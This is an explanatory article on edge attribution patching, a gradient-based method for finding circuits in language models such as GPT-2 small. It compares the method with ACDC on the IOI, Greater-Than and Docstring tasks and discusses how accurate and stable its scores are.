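# Edge Attribution Patching for Fast Automated Circuit Discovery

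## How edge attribution patching works

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates how much each internal connection of a language model matters to a particular task. It is a method from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained neural networks. It is mainly used to find circuits, which are small sets of components and connections meant to explain one behaviour of the model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced EAP to automate this search, which had previously required a lot of either human effort or computing. EAP uses two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model on a prompt) and one backward pass (the gradient computation also used in training) to score every connection, however many there are.

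### The model as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. In each layer, the attention heads and the MLP, or feed-forward layer, take the stream as input and add their output vectors to it. Attention heads move information between positions, while an MLP works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token a more probable continuation.

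Each component adds its output to a running sum, so the input to any component is the embedding plus the outputs of all the components before it. This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph in which the nodes are the attention heads and MLPs, and each edge carries one node's output into a later node's input. An early head has an edge even to a head several layers later, because the early head's output is still part of the sum.

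*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each that is the usual test subject in this field. This is exactly the number of edges in a graph where each head has three separate inputs, each MLP has one, the final output has one, and an edge joins each input to every upstream node, including the embedding. A head's three inputs are the query and key, which determine where the head looks, and the value, which determines what it brings back. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), whose ACDC algorithm searches the same kind of graph, notes that the graph could be more detailed, with nodes split by token position or with single neurons as nodes.

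A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. The standard example is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small does this using 26 attention heads, grouped into seven classes.

### A pair of prompts and a number

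To find out which edges matter for IOI, a researcher compares a clean prompt with a corrupted one. In his 2023 blog post *Attribution Patching*, Neel Nanda uses the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ...", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the correct completion is "John".

The two prompts are nearly identical, so the parts of the model that detect English, or determine that a name should come next, behave much the same way on both and drop out of the comparison. This leaves the parts that track which name is the indirect object. A different corruption would isolate a different circuit, so the choice of prompt pair determines which circuit can be found. For example, Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves John and Mary about equally likely. Heimersheim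 and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that this kind of change also picks up the parts of the model that detect that a name is repeated.

The comparison also needs a metric, a single number computed from the model's output. For IOI, this is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. A component that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't affect it. Nanda prefers the logit difference to the probability of the right answer partly because it is close to a linear function of the final residual stream, whereas the probability may barely change even when a component contributes half of what the model needs to produce the right answer.

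### Activation patching

Activation patching measures an edge's importance directly. One runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores its internal activations, then runs it on the clean prompt with the activation on a single edge replaced by its stored corrupted value, and records the metric, here the logit difference. Only the receiving node receives the replacement; every other node still gets the sender's clean output. If the logit difference drops sharply, the edge was carrying something the model needed to favor "Mary". Syed and colleagues take the absolute size of the change as the edge's true effect, which EAP tries to estimate.

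One can also patch clean values into the corrupted run and check whether the right answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and call patching corrupted values into the clean run noising. They stress that the two are not symmetric, because noising shows which activations are necessary for the model's behaviour, while denoising shows which are sufficient to restore it. If two heads do the same job and either is enough alone, corrupting one changes nothing, so noising one component at a time misses both. If the model needs both heads together, noising them one at a time finds both, but denoising them one at a time finds neither. EAP estimates the noising effect, so even a perfect estimate would miss a redundant pair.

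Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each edge, so testing every edge in GPT-2 small takes 32,491 runs. Larger models have more edges, and each run takes more compute. Nanda calculated that in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes about 120,000 forward passes. The gradient method needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Since a backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, a 30,000-fold reduction. The same calculation for the edges of GPT-2 small gives a reduction of about 8,000-fold, not counting a little arithmetic per edge.

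### The linear estimate

The saving comes from replacing the experiment with a first-order Taylor expansion, that is, a straight-line approximation to the metric around the clean run. Take one edge. Let z be the vector it carries on the clean prompt and z′ the vector it carries on the corrupted prompt. Write M(z) for the metric when the edge carries z and everything else proceeds from the clean prompt as normal; this is just the metric on the ordinary clean run. Let g be the gradient of M with respect to the edge's value, taken at z: a vector that gives, for each coordinate, how fast the logit difference changes as that coordinate increases. Then

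M(z′) ≈ M(z) + (z′ − z) · g

and moving M(z) to the left gives the estimated effect of the patch:

EAP score = (z′ − z) · g

Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of patching an edge by subtracting the clean activation from the corrupted activation and taking the dot product of the difference with the metric's gradient. The estimate is exact if the metric changes linearly between the two activations, but it generally doesn't because the network has many nonlinear steps.

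These vectors have 768 coordinates in GPT-2 small, but this example uses two. Suppose a head's output is (1, 2) on the clean prompt and (0, 2.5) on the corrupted one, and the gradient at the receiving node's input is (0.4, −0.2). The change in output is (−1, 0.5), so the score is (−1)(0.4) + (0.5)(−0.2) = −0.4 − 0.1 = −0.5. Corrupting this edge should therefore lower the logit difference by about 0.5, for example from 3 on the clean run to roughly 2.5 on the patched run.

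An edge can score zero in two ways. First, the sender's output may be the same on both prompts. This happens at every position before the second name in the IOI pair, because GPT-2's output at each position depends only on the words up to that point, which are the same in both prompts. Second, the output may change a lot, but in a direction the metric is insensitive to. In the example, a change of (1, 2) is larger than the one above, but its score is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.

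### Why one backward pass is enough

All edges into a node share the same gradient, so the formula does not require a separate gradient for each edge. The input to a receiving node is the sum of the contributions that reach it through the residual stream, so a small change to one sender's contribution changes the total by the same amount. The gradient with respect to an edge therefore equals the gradient with respect to the receiving node's input. Syed and colleagues give the example of an edge from the first head in layer 0 to the query input of the first head in layer 1. The gradient at that query input applies to this edge and every other edge that ends there. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, already produces these values on its way from the output back to the embedding.

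Now suppose a second head, whose output changes by (0.5, 0) between the prompts, feeds the same node. That head's score is (0.5)(0.4) = 0.2, and computing it requires no further runs of the model.

The gradient must be taken at the receiver's own input, because the gradient of the whole residual stream would also include the effect on every other node downstream. Nanda suggests picturing a copy of the stream, made just before the receiving node and read only by that node, and differentiating with respect to the copy. Each head therefore needs separate gradients for its query, key and value inputs. The graph that Syed and colleagues took from ACDC also contains a few edges inside heads, which link a head's input to its query, key and value vectors. These edges don't involve a sum, and the same backward pass supplies their gradients directly.

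Once the gradients are stored, the scores are quick to compute. Nanda observes that a single matrix multiplication gives the scores for all sender-receiver pairs, with the output changes of all senders stacked in one matrix and the input gradients of all receivers in the other. Because the approximation is linear, the scores of all edges into an input, including the one from the embedding, sum to the estimated effect of patching that whole input at once.

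### The algorithm

The full procedure takes a model, a set of prompt pairs and a metric, and goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every node's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompts, store the outputs again, compute the metric, and make one backward pass from the metric, storing the gradient at every node's input.
3. For each edge, subtract the sender's clean output from its corrupted output, take the dot product with the receiver's gradient, and add up the results over token positions.
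4. Average over the prompt pairs.
5. Sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top k as the circuit.

The prompts in a pair must line up token by token because step 3 subtracts activations position by position. The method does not fix k, and Syed and colleagues report their results over the whole range of values. *Beyond Patching* (November 2026) still describes EAP as two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of edges.

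With the subtraction in this order, a negative score means that corrupting the edge should lower the logit difference, so the edge helps the model predict "Mary". A positive score means that the edge works against the right answer. On IOI, the signs fit the roles that Wang and colleagues had identified for two groups of heads. Name mover heads copy the indirect object's name to the output, and negative name mover heads make that name less likely. Syed and colleagues found a mean score of −0.09 for edges leaving name mover heads and +0.31 for edges leaving negative name mover heads. Edges from the classes of heads that act earlier in the circuit had scores of both signs, centred near zero.

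The ranking still ignores the sign, because a circuit is supposed to describe what the model does, including the parts that hurt its performance. Hanna and colleagues note that keeping only the edges with a helpful sign would produce a circuit that performs better on the task but leaves out components with a significant negative effect. In the example above, the edge at −0.5 ranks ahead of the edge at 0.2, which ranks ahead of the edge at zero.

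The code published with the paper sums the signed products over all prompts and positions and takes the absolute value only at the end. An edge that helps on half of the prompts and does equal harm on the other half will therefore score close to zero and fall out of the circuit. The paper's own description reads most naturally as averaging the absolute scores of the separate pairs, which would keep that edge. The code also subtracts in the opposite order, clean minus corrupted, so its raw scores have the reverse sign, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

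### Why KL divergence cannot be the metric

Edge attribution patching does not work with every metric. Conmy and colleagues had recommended that ACDC use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it would compare the patched and unpatched models' predictions for the next token. It can be used for any prediction task without specifying a right and a wrong answer, and Conmy and colleagues also found it the most robust of the metrics they tried.

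The divergence fails completely for EAP because every edge gets a score of zero. EAP takes its gradient at the clean run, where the two distributions are identical and the divergence is zero. Since the divergence can never be negative, this is its minimum, and a smooth function has zero slope in every direction at a minimum. Similarly, the slope of x² is zero at x = 0, even though moving to x = 1 raises its value to 1. Activation patching does not have this problem because it makes the change and measures the resulting divergence.

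Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference, which are not at a minimum on the clean run. These metrics require someone to specify which answers to compare for each task. EAP-IG, a later variant by Hanna and colleagues, also works with metrics that are at a minimum on the clean run, because it takes gradients at points between the corrupted and the clean input.

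### Origins

Most of the mathematics behind EAP existed before the method had its name. Nanda's post introduced attribution patching, the linear estimate of activation patching. In it he wrote up an unfinished project from his time at the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2022, and he credits Chris Olah, then his colleague, with suggesting gradient-based approximations. Most of the post concerns single activations, but one part extends the idea to the path between two components. As in EAP, the change in the sender's output is multiplied by the gradient at the receiver's input. Nanda tried this on pairs of heads in the IOI circuit and recovered some of the key connections. A related pruning method from 2019 ranks attention heads by the product of their output and its gradient, and Conmy and colleagues had already adapted it to use corrupted activations.

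Unlike EAP, Nanda's version patches clean values into the corrupted run and takes the gradient there, though he said the technique works just as well in the other direction. He called it an "exploratory, hypothesis-generating technique, not a confirmatory technique" and suggested checking the highest-scoring activations with real patching. He also said the estimate might be useful in ACDC, which was still in development.

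That combination came out of a hackathon at ARENA, an interpretability training programme. Syed and Rager worked with Lucy Farnik and Rusheb Shah under Conmy's supervision, and the project won first prize. The prototype scored and pruned whole heads, according to its project page, *arena hackathon attribution patching*, though the page also gives the formula for a pair of sending and receiving heads. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Syed and Rager had the idea of combining ACDC with attribution patching, and Conmy advised scoring edges instead of nodes. Syed then obtained the first results showing this approach beating ACDC.

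The paper appeared as a preprint in October 2023, and Syed and colleagues presented it as a poster that year at a NeurIPS workshop on attributing model behaviour. The final version, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), came out in November 2024 in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models.

Later writers disagree about whom to credit. Hanna and colleagues attribute EAP to Nanda, and so does *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on editing the knowledge stored in language models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, credits Syed and colleagues with extending attribution patching to edges. The edge formula is in Nanda's post. Syed and colleagues say their argument for a single backward pass is essentially his, but they supplied the name, the step that turns a table of scores into a circuit, and the first systematic tests against circuits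 found by hand.

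## Recovering known circuits, and the comparison with ACDC

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on three tasks for which other researchers had already worked out a circuit by hand. They treated these circuits as correct and checked whether EAP ranked their edges above the rest. They mainly compared EAP with Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, which searches for circuits using real activation patching.

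### How ACDC works

ACDC starts from the whole graph and works back from the output, testing one edge at a time.

1. Go to the unvisited node nearest the output and list its incoming edges.
2. Replace the activation on one of these edges with its value from the corrupted prompt, run the model and measure the metric.
3. If the metric gets worse by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge, which means leaving the corrupted value in place for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore the edge.
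4. Repeat until no edges remain to be tested. The surviving edges are the circuit.

In one IOI run with KL divergence as the metric, Conmy and colleagues set τ to 0.0575. At a divergence of 0.30, for example, ACDC would remove an edge if cutting it raised the divergence to 0.32, and would then compare the next edge with 0.32. It would keep the edge if cutting it raised the divergence to 0.40. The run ended with nine attention heads, all in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. With τ at 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges. It recovered edges between the negative name mover heads, which the first run had missed, but also kept several heads that are not in the hand-found circuit.

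ACDC tests each edge in a model that it has already partly pruned, while EAP scores every edge against the intact model. EAP can therefore miss a redundant pair of edges, whereas ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other, which is now necessary. The drawback is that ACDC's result depends on the order in which it tests the edges.

### Scoring a method against a known circuit

Two rates measure how closely a method's proposed circuit matches the known circuit. The true positive rate is the share of the known circuit's edges that the method kept, and the false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it kept. Suppose a graph has 100 edges, 10 of them in the known circuit, and a method keeps 15 edges, including 8 of those 10. Its true positive rate is 8/10, or 80%, and its false positive rate is 7/90, or about 8%.

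Both rates rise as the method keeps more edges. Plotting one against the other for every circuit size gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. For a method that ranks edges, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the known circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.5. Researchers can trace the whole curve by moving the cutoff on one set of EAP scores, whereas ACDC needs a new run for every value of τ.

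The AUC can make a method look better than it is when the circuit is small. The known circuit for Greater-Than, one of the three tasks, has 262 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,500 edges. At a false positive rate of 1%, a method would include more than 300 wrong edges, so over half of its circuit would be wrong even if it found every correct edge.

### The 2023 experiment

Two of the tasks, IOI and Greater-Than, use GPT-2 small. In Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence saying that something lasted from one year to another in the same century, and the metric is the probability it gives to later years minus the probability it gives to earlier ones. In the third task, Docstring, a four-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs has to predict the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The model's graph has only 1,377 edges, 37 of which are in the answer key.

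On each task, Syed and colleagues compared EAP with two versions of ACDC, one using the task's own metric and one using KL divergence. On Docstring, they also ranked edges by their measured activation patching effects. Measuring these effects on GPT-2 small would have taken too much compute. EAP had the highest AUC on IOI and Greater-Than, but ACDC with KL divergence beat it on Docstring. EAP had the higher AUC on average, although three tasks on two small models are weak evidence for a general ranking.

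EAP scores varied more among edges in the known circuit than among other edges. On IOI, the standard deviation was 0.1403 inside the circuit and 0.0083 outside it. Both groups had means close to zero, so the size of the scores separates them. Only six edges outside the circuit scored beyond ±0.25. On Greater-Than, the standard deviation was about 12 times as large inside the circuit as outside (0.0270 against 0.0022). On Docstring, where EAP did worse than ACDC, it was only about four times as large (0.8054 against 0.2127).

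EAP beats ACDC even though it only approximates the activation patching that ACDC performs. On IOI, part of the reason is probably how the two methods treat harmful edges. When ACDC uses the logit difference, it keeps an edge only if deleting it lowers the logit difference by more than a threshold. Deleting an edge from a negative name mover head tends to raise the logit difference, so ACDC removes it, and Conmy and colleagues found that this version missed the negative name movers at every threshold. EAP ranks edges by absolute score, so it tends to keep these edges. This advantage comes from ignoring the sign of the score, not from using gradients. ACDC with KL divergence can also find these heads, but only at low thresholds that let in many other heads.

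### Speed

The case for EAP is much stronger on speed. Like plain activation patching, ACDC needs about one forward pass per edge. A single run on GPT-2 small therefore takes roughly 32,500 passes, while EAP takes the equivalent of four. Drawing an ROC curve from 20 thresholds would take ACDC around 650,000 passes.

The number of passes ACDC needs grows quadratically with the number of nodes, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues wrote in their 2023 preprint. It depends on the number of edges, each of which joins a pair of nodes, and n nodes form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Counting a head's query, key and value inputs separately at most triples this. Doubling the number of nodes therefore gives about four times as many edges.

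Real models fit the quadratic pattern. GPT-2 small has 158 nodes, including the embedding and the output, and GPT-2 XL has 1,250, about 8 times as many. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) reports 2,235,025 edges for GPT-2 XL, about 69 times as many as for GPT-2 small. The number of complete paths from input to output does grow exponentially with the number of layers, but ACDC doesn't test paths. The published version of the EAP paper omits the sentence.

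Measured times agree with the arithmetic. Wu and Barez ran both methods on a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large, using an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor. ACDC took about 18,000 seconds (five hours) and EAP took less than 10, so they excluded ACDC from the rest of their work.

In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) also used an A100. They found that ACDC often took hours, while EAP was about as fast as their own method, CD-T, which takes seconds. However, ACDC's runtime depends a lot on how detailed the graph is. Conmy and colleagues finished an IOI run on an A100 in eight minutes by not splitting heads into query, key and value inputs, which leaves about a third as many edges.

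CD-T is an alternative to EAP that needs no gradients, so it avoids the zero-gradient problem that rules out KL divergence for EAP. It splits a head's output into its average over a reference set of prompts and the deviation from that average, then carries the two parts through the network separately to measure how much of the deviation reaches the output. CD-T averaged an AUC of 97% on the same three tasks and did slightly better than EAP on IOI and Greater-Than. Hsu and colleagues attribute CD-T's lead largely to its success with negative name movers and with backup heads, which do little until another head fails. However, they scored all the methods on finding attention heads, so their results are weak evidence about which method ranks edges best.

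### The claim to beat "all existing methods"

According to the abstract of the EAP paper, the method outperforms all existing ones. Besides ACDC, these included Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) and subnetwork probing. HISP is a 2019 pruning method that Conmy and colleagues adapted to corrupted activations, which makes it essentially attribution patching applied to nodes. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn a mask that mixes each node's clean and corrupted activations, with the aim of switching off as many nodes as possible while preserving the model's predictions.

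Syed and colleagues ran neither method. In the preprint, they argued that ACDC had already beaten both, and that EAP was competitive with ACDC while using much less compute. The published version omits this argument but keeps the claim.

Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a set of course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, cast doubt on the first step. They report an average AUC of 0.596 for ACDC and 0.692 for subnetwork probing. Those averages appear to come from an earlier draft of the ACDC paper. Its later tables show that the winner depends on the metric. These are the AUCs for recovering edges, using corrupted activations:

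| Task | Metric | ACDC | HISP | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 |
| IOI | Task metric | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 |
| Greater-Than | Task metric | 0.461 | 0.706 | 0.812 |
| Docstring | Task metric | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.942 |

With KL divergence, ACDC does best on all three tasks. It also does best on all three when the methods are tested on recovering nodes, which is a fairer test because HISP and subnetwork probing select nodes and then keep every edge between them. With the task metrics, ACDC comes last on IOI and does worse than chance on Greater-Than. Averaged over these three tasks and two more on toy models, ACDC scores 0.58 with the task metrics, against 0.64 for subnetwork probing and 0.72 for HISP.

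The claim that EAP beats the older methods, subnetwork probing and HISP, probably holds on IOI and Greater-Than, assuming that the two papers' experiments are comparable. On both tasks, ACDC with KL divergence scored higher than either older method did with either metric, and EAP beat that version of ACDC. The same argument doesn't work for Docstring, where EAP lost to ACDC and could have lost to subnetwork probing too. HISP had already shown that gradients could beat ACDC when both used the task metric, scoring 0.836 to ACDC's 0.589 on IOI.

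### How good are the answer keys?

Syed and colleagues point out that circuits found by hand are imperfect, which adds noise to every comparison with them. They also note that such comparisons are impossible on tasks nobody has yet explained, where an automated method would be most useful.

The reference circuits involved much guesswork. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit mainly as groups of heads that feed one another. To list its edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next and added all the links to and from the MLPs, which gave 1,041 edges. The researchers who found the Docstring circuit had no software for testing single edges, so its 37 edges include some that they only suspected were important. When Conmy and colleagues ran that circuit on its own, the average logit difference fell from the full model's 0.48 to −1.6, meaning that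 it favored a wrong variable name. A 258-edge circuit from ACDC scored 0.58. A method can therefore be penalized on Docstring for including edges that the model uses. Testing a circuit's faithfulness, meaning whether it reproduces the model's behavior, requires no reference circuit.

A reference circuit can also be right for one experiment and wrong for another. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this with the two toy models from the ACDC paper, whose algorithms are known exactly because the models were compiled by a program rather than trained. One model computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. An edge from its input to an attention head carries only the position of each character, which is the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. Patching in the corrupted value therefore changes nothing and gives no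 reason to keep the edge. Replacing the activation with zeros destroys the position information, so the edge is essential by that test.

Conmy and colleagues defined the correct toy-model circuits by replacing activations with zeros, but ran the search methods with corrupted activations. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for both, ACDC, subnetwork probing and an edge-level version of HISP (in effect, EAP) all recovered both circuits perfectly. The poor toy-model results in the five-task averages therefore reflect how the correct circuits were defined more than how well the methods work.

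The same problem could affect the main experiment. According to Miller and colleagues' survey of earlier work, the original IOI study replaced activations with averages at specific token positions, and the Docstring study restored clean activations in a corrupted run. Only the Greater-Than study patched corrupted activations into a clean run at all positions, as EAP's estimate assumes. EAP's win on Greater-Than is therefore the least likely of the three results to be affected by this problem.

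### Running EAP first, then ACDC

EAP's scores matched the measured effects only weakly on Docstring, so Syed and colleagues tried using ACDC to correct EAP's mistakes. They used EAP to discard the lowest-scoring edges, then ran ACDC on the rest, varying the two thresholds independently. The combination recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone, and they recommend it for future work.

Running ACDC on the graph left after EAP pruning also takes much less compute than running it on the full graph. If EAP cuts GPT-2 small down to 1,000 edges, ACDC needs about 1,000 forward passes instead of 32,491. But ACDC can only remove edges, so it can't bring back one that EAP wrongly discarded. The evidence for better recovery comes from only one task, where the combination was compared only with EAP alone. ACDC with KL divergence had already beaten EAP on that task, so the experiment doesn't establish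 that the combination finds better circuits than ACDC alone.

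## How accurate and stable the edge scores are

An EAP score predicts what activation patching would measure on the same edge, so one can check it by running the patch. Syed and colleagues did this on Docstring and fitted a straight line to the measured effects plotted against the EAP scores. The line had a slope of 0.531, and the scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27).

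They took the slope to mean that EAP makes effects look twice as large as they are. The slope alone doesn't show this, because it also depends on how well the two quantities agree:

slope = correlation × (spread of measured effects ÷ spread of EAP scores)

The slope of 0.531 reflects weak agreement between EAP scores and measured effects, not a general doubling of the effects by EAP. The correlation is the square root of R², about 0.52, so the spread of the measured effects is 0.531/0.52, or about 1.02, times the spread of the scores. If EAP simply doubled every effect, that ratio would be 0.5 and R² would be 1. Fitting the line the other way, to predict scores from effects, would give a slope of 0.27/0.531, or about 0.51, which by the same reasoning would mean that EAP halves every effect.

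By contrast, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the exact effects of edges in a larger model, GPT-2 small, on IOI and Greater-Than, and found that EAP scores were generally smaller than those effects. Docstring, where EAP did worse than ACDC, may also be unusually hard for EAP.

### Where the straight line overestimates

EAP badly overestimates some Docstring edges. Syed and colleagues examined the highest-scoring edge, which runs from the embedding to the key input of a layer 1 head. They gradually moved its activation from the clean value to the corrupted one and measured the logit difference along the way. The curve was concave and flattened as the activation neared the corrupted value. Fully corrupting the edge raised the logit difference only slightly, but EAP predicted a much larger rise because it extrapolates from the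 initial slope.

Two other outlying edges, from the embedding to layer 3 heads, behaved the same way. Syed and colleagues suggest that a blend of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model, and that edges between other components don't have this problem.

Suppose the metric changes by 2t − t² as t goes from 0 (clean) to 1 (corrupted). The slope at t = 0 is 2, so EAP predicts a change of 2, but the true change is 1. The second derivative is −2, and adding half of it to the estimate gives exactly 1. EAP-IG is based on averaging the slope over the whole path, which also gives 1 here.

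### Important components with scores near zero

Researchers can catch overestimates fairly easily by checking the top-scoring edges with real patching. Edges that score near zero usually go unchecked, so false negatives are easier to miss. In *AtP\** (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues described two ways attribution patching produces false negatives.

One source of error is saturated attention. A head converts its raw attention scores into weights with the softmax function, which is almost flat when one token dominates. If a head chooses between two tokens and the first has a raw score 10 points higher, the first token's weight is 0.99995 and the slope is only about 0.000045 per point. If a corrupted query reverses the difference to −10, that weight falls by almost 1, but the linear estimate predicts a fall of only 0.0009. To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax with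 the patched query or key and use gradients only for the steps after it.

Scores can also be wrong because opposing effects cancel. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.0 through one route and lowers it by 0.7 through another, for a total effect of 0.3. If the gradient-based estimate of the second effect is −0.98, the estimated total is 0.02 and the component appears irrelevant. To counter this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass with the gradient blocked at a different layer each time, then average the absolute scores. EAP separates some opposing effects by scoring each of a node's outgoing edges separately, but effects can still cancel within one edge's score when opposing routes begin at the node that receives the edge.

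### Correcting the estimate

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, asked where most of the error comes from. They extended the Taylor expansion by one term. With δ for the change in a component's activation and g for the gradient,

true effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that activation. It captures the curvature that the whole network after the component adds to the response. The curvature of the component's own activation function was a poor substitute. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated, and using the activation function's curvature as a correction produced errors above 750%.

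Their correction adds the middle term to the usual score. Computing this term takes one more backward pass, because it needs only the Hessian-vector product Hδ and not the full matrix. They also divide the size of the middle term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A high value warns that the estimate may be unreliable. In the 2t − t² example, the score is 1/2 = 0.5, which equals the error as a share of the estimate.

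On Pythia-410M, a small open research model, a score cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. Computing the score requires the same term as the correction, so flagging saves work only if the next step takes more compute than the correction.

The main test looked at the five components with the largest true effects. The error is the average gap between estimated and true effect, as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are some of Zhang and Wang's results for attention heads:

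| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

On Pythia-410M, adding a single second-order correction to the linear estimate more than doubled the error. A second-order approximation is accurate only near its starting point, and these patches were too large for it. The error also grows in a simple example where the metric changes by 1 − e^(−3t). At t = 1 the true change is 0.95 and the linear estimate is 3, but adding the second-order term of −4.5 gives −1.5. Splitting the path into five steps and correcting each one gives 0.88. The five-step version reduced the error in every row of the table, though most of the error remained on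 factual completion.

The correction is fast only if it uses one Hessian-vector product for all components at once. Each component's result then also includes its interactions with all the others, which activation patching of a single component doesn't measure. Removing those interactions exactly requires a separate product for each component, which loses much of EAP's speed advantage.

These tests cover heads, neurons and other components, not edges, and accuracy varied a lot by component. In Pythia-410M, the median error was about 4% for attention heads, about 35% for neurons patched before their activation function, and about 4% for neurons patched after it. An edge into an MLP or a head's query or key also leads straight into a nonlinear step, so its score may be less accurate than the results for heads suggest.

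### Using a few exact measurements

A later method, Guided-AP, corrects attribution patching without second derivatives. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors have the same sign on a given prompt. They therefore measure a small, varied sample of components exactly and correct all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. If the sampled estimates are typically 0.01 too high, for example, they subtract 0.01 from the rest. They use the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

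This cut the average error on neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. Both approaches identified the ten largest effects almost perfectly, so the improvement was in how accurately the sizes of effects were estimated rather than in which components ranked highest.

Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so measurements on earlier prompts can correct a component's average score on later ones. For attention heads, Zhang and colleagues reduced the error of these averages by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but the same procedure increased the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. They had taken the calibration measurements mostly from components with large estimates, and they think this biased sample caused the increase. They didn't test the method on edges.

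### Why inaccurate scores can still rank well

EAP uses its scores only to rank edges, so an error matters only if it changes the ranking. Suppose four edges have true effects of 1.0, 0.6, 0.02 and 0.01, and EAP scores them 2.0, 0.7, 0.03 and 0. The first score is off by 100%, but the ranking is unchanged. Real scores are similarly uneven, with most close to zero, so moderate errors rarely cause EAP to rank an unimportant edge above an important one.

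Zhang and Wang's results show that attribution patching can rank heads more accurately even where its errors in score size are larger. On factual completion in Gemma-2-2B, its top-five error was 52%, but its ranking of all 208 heads had a Kendall correlation of 0.72 with the true ranking, which means it put about 86% of pairs in the right order. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the top-five error was only 22%, but the correlation was 0.35, or about 68% of pairs in the right order.

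Errors matter most when they are much larger for one component than for the others. On IOI in GPT-2 small, one of the heads that detect a repeated name had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest among the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a 20-head circuit would have left it out. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Even without the correction, 19 of attribution patching's top 20 heads were correct.

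### How much scores vary between prompts

EAP averages each edge's score over many prompts, but the score can vary a lot between prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. In GPT-2 small, it was often about 0.5 for exact effects and often above 1 for EAP scores. Because the exact effects also vary, much of the variation reflects real differences in how much an edge matters from prompt to prompt.

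The average can still be reliable. If the coefficient of variation is 1 and the prompts are independent, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 10% of the mean. But averaging can't remove errors that recur in the same direction, such as those Guided-AP is designed to learn.

Choosing a circuit also requires a cutoff, and small changes in the scores can move edges across it. To test this, Méloux and colleagues created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random, with repeats, from the original one, and found a circuit for each using EAP-IG rather than plain EAP. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the average was 0.67, equivalent to two 100-edge circuits sharing 80 edges. On subject–verb agreement in the same model, every dataset gave the same circuit.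 On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the average was 0.39.

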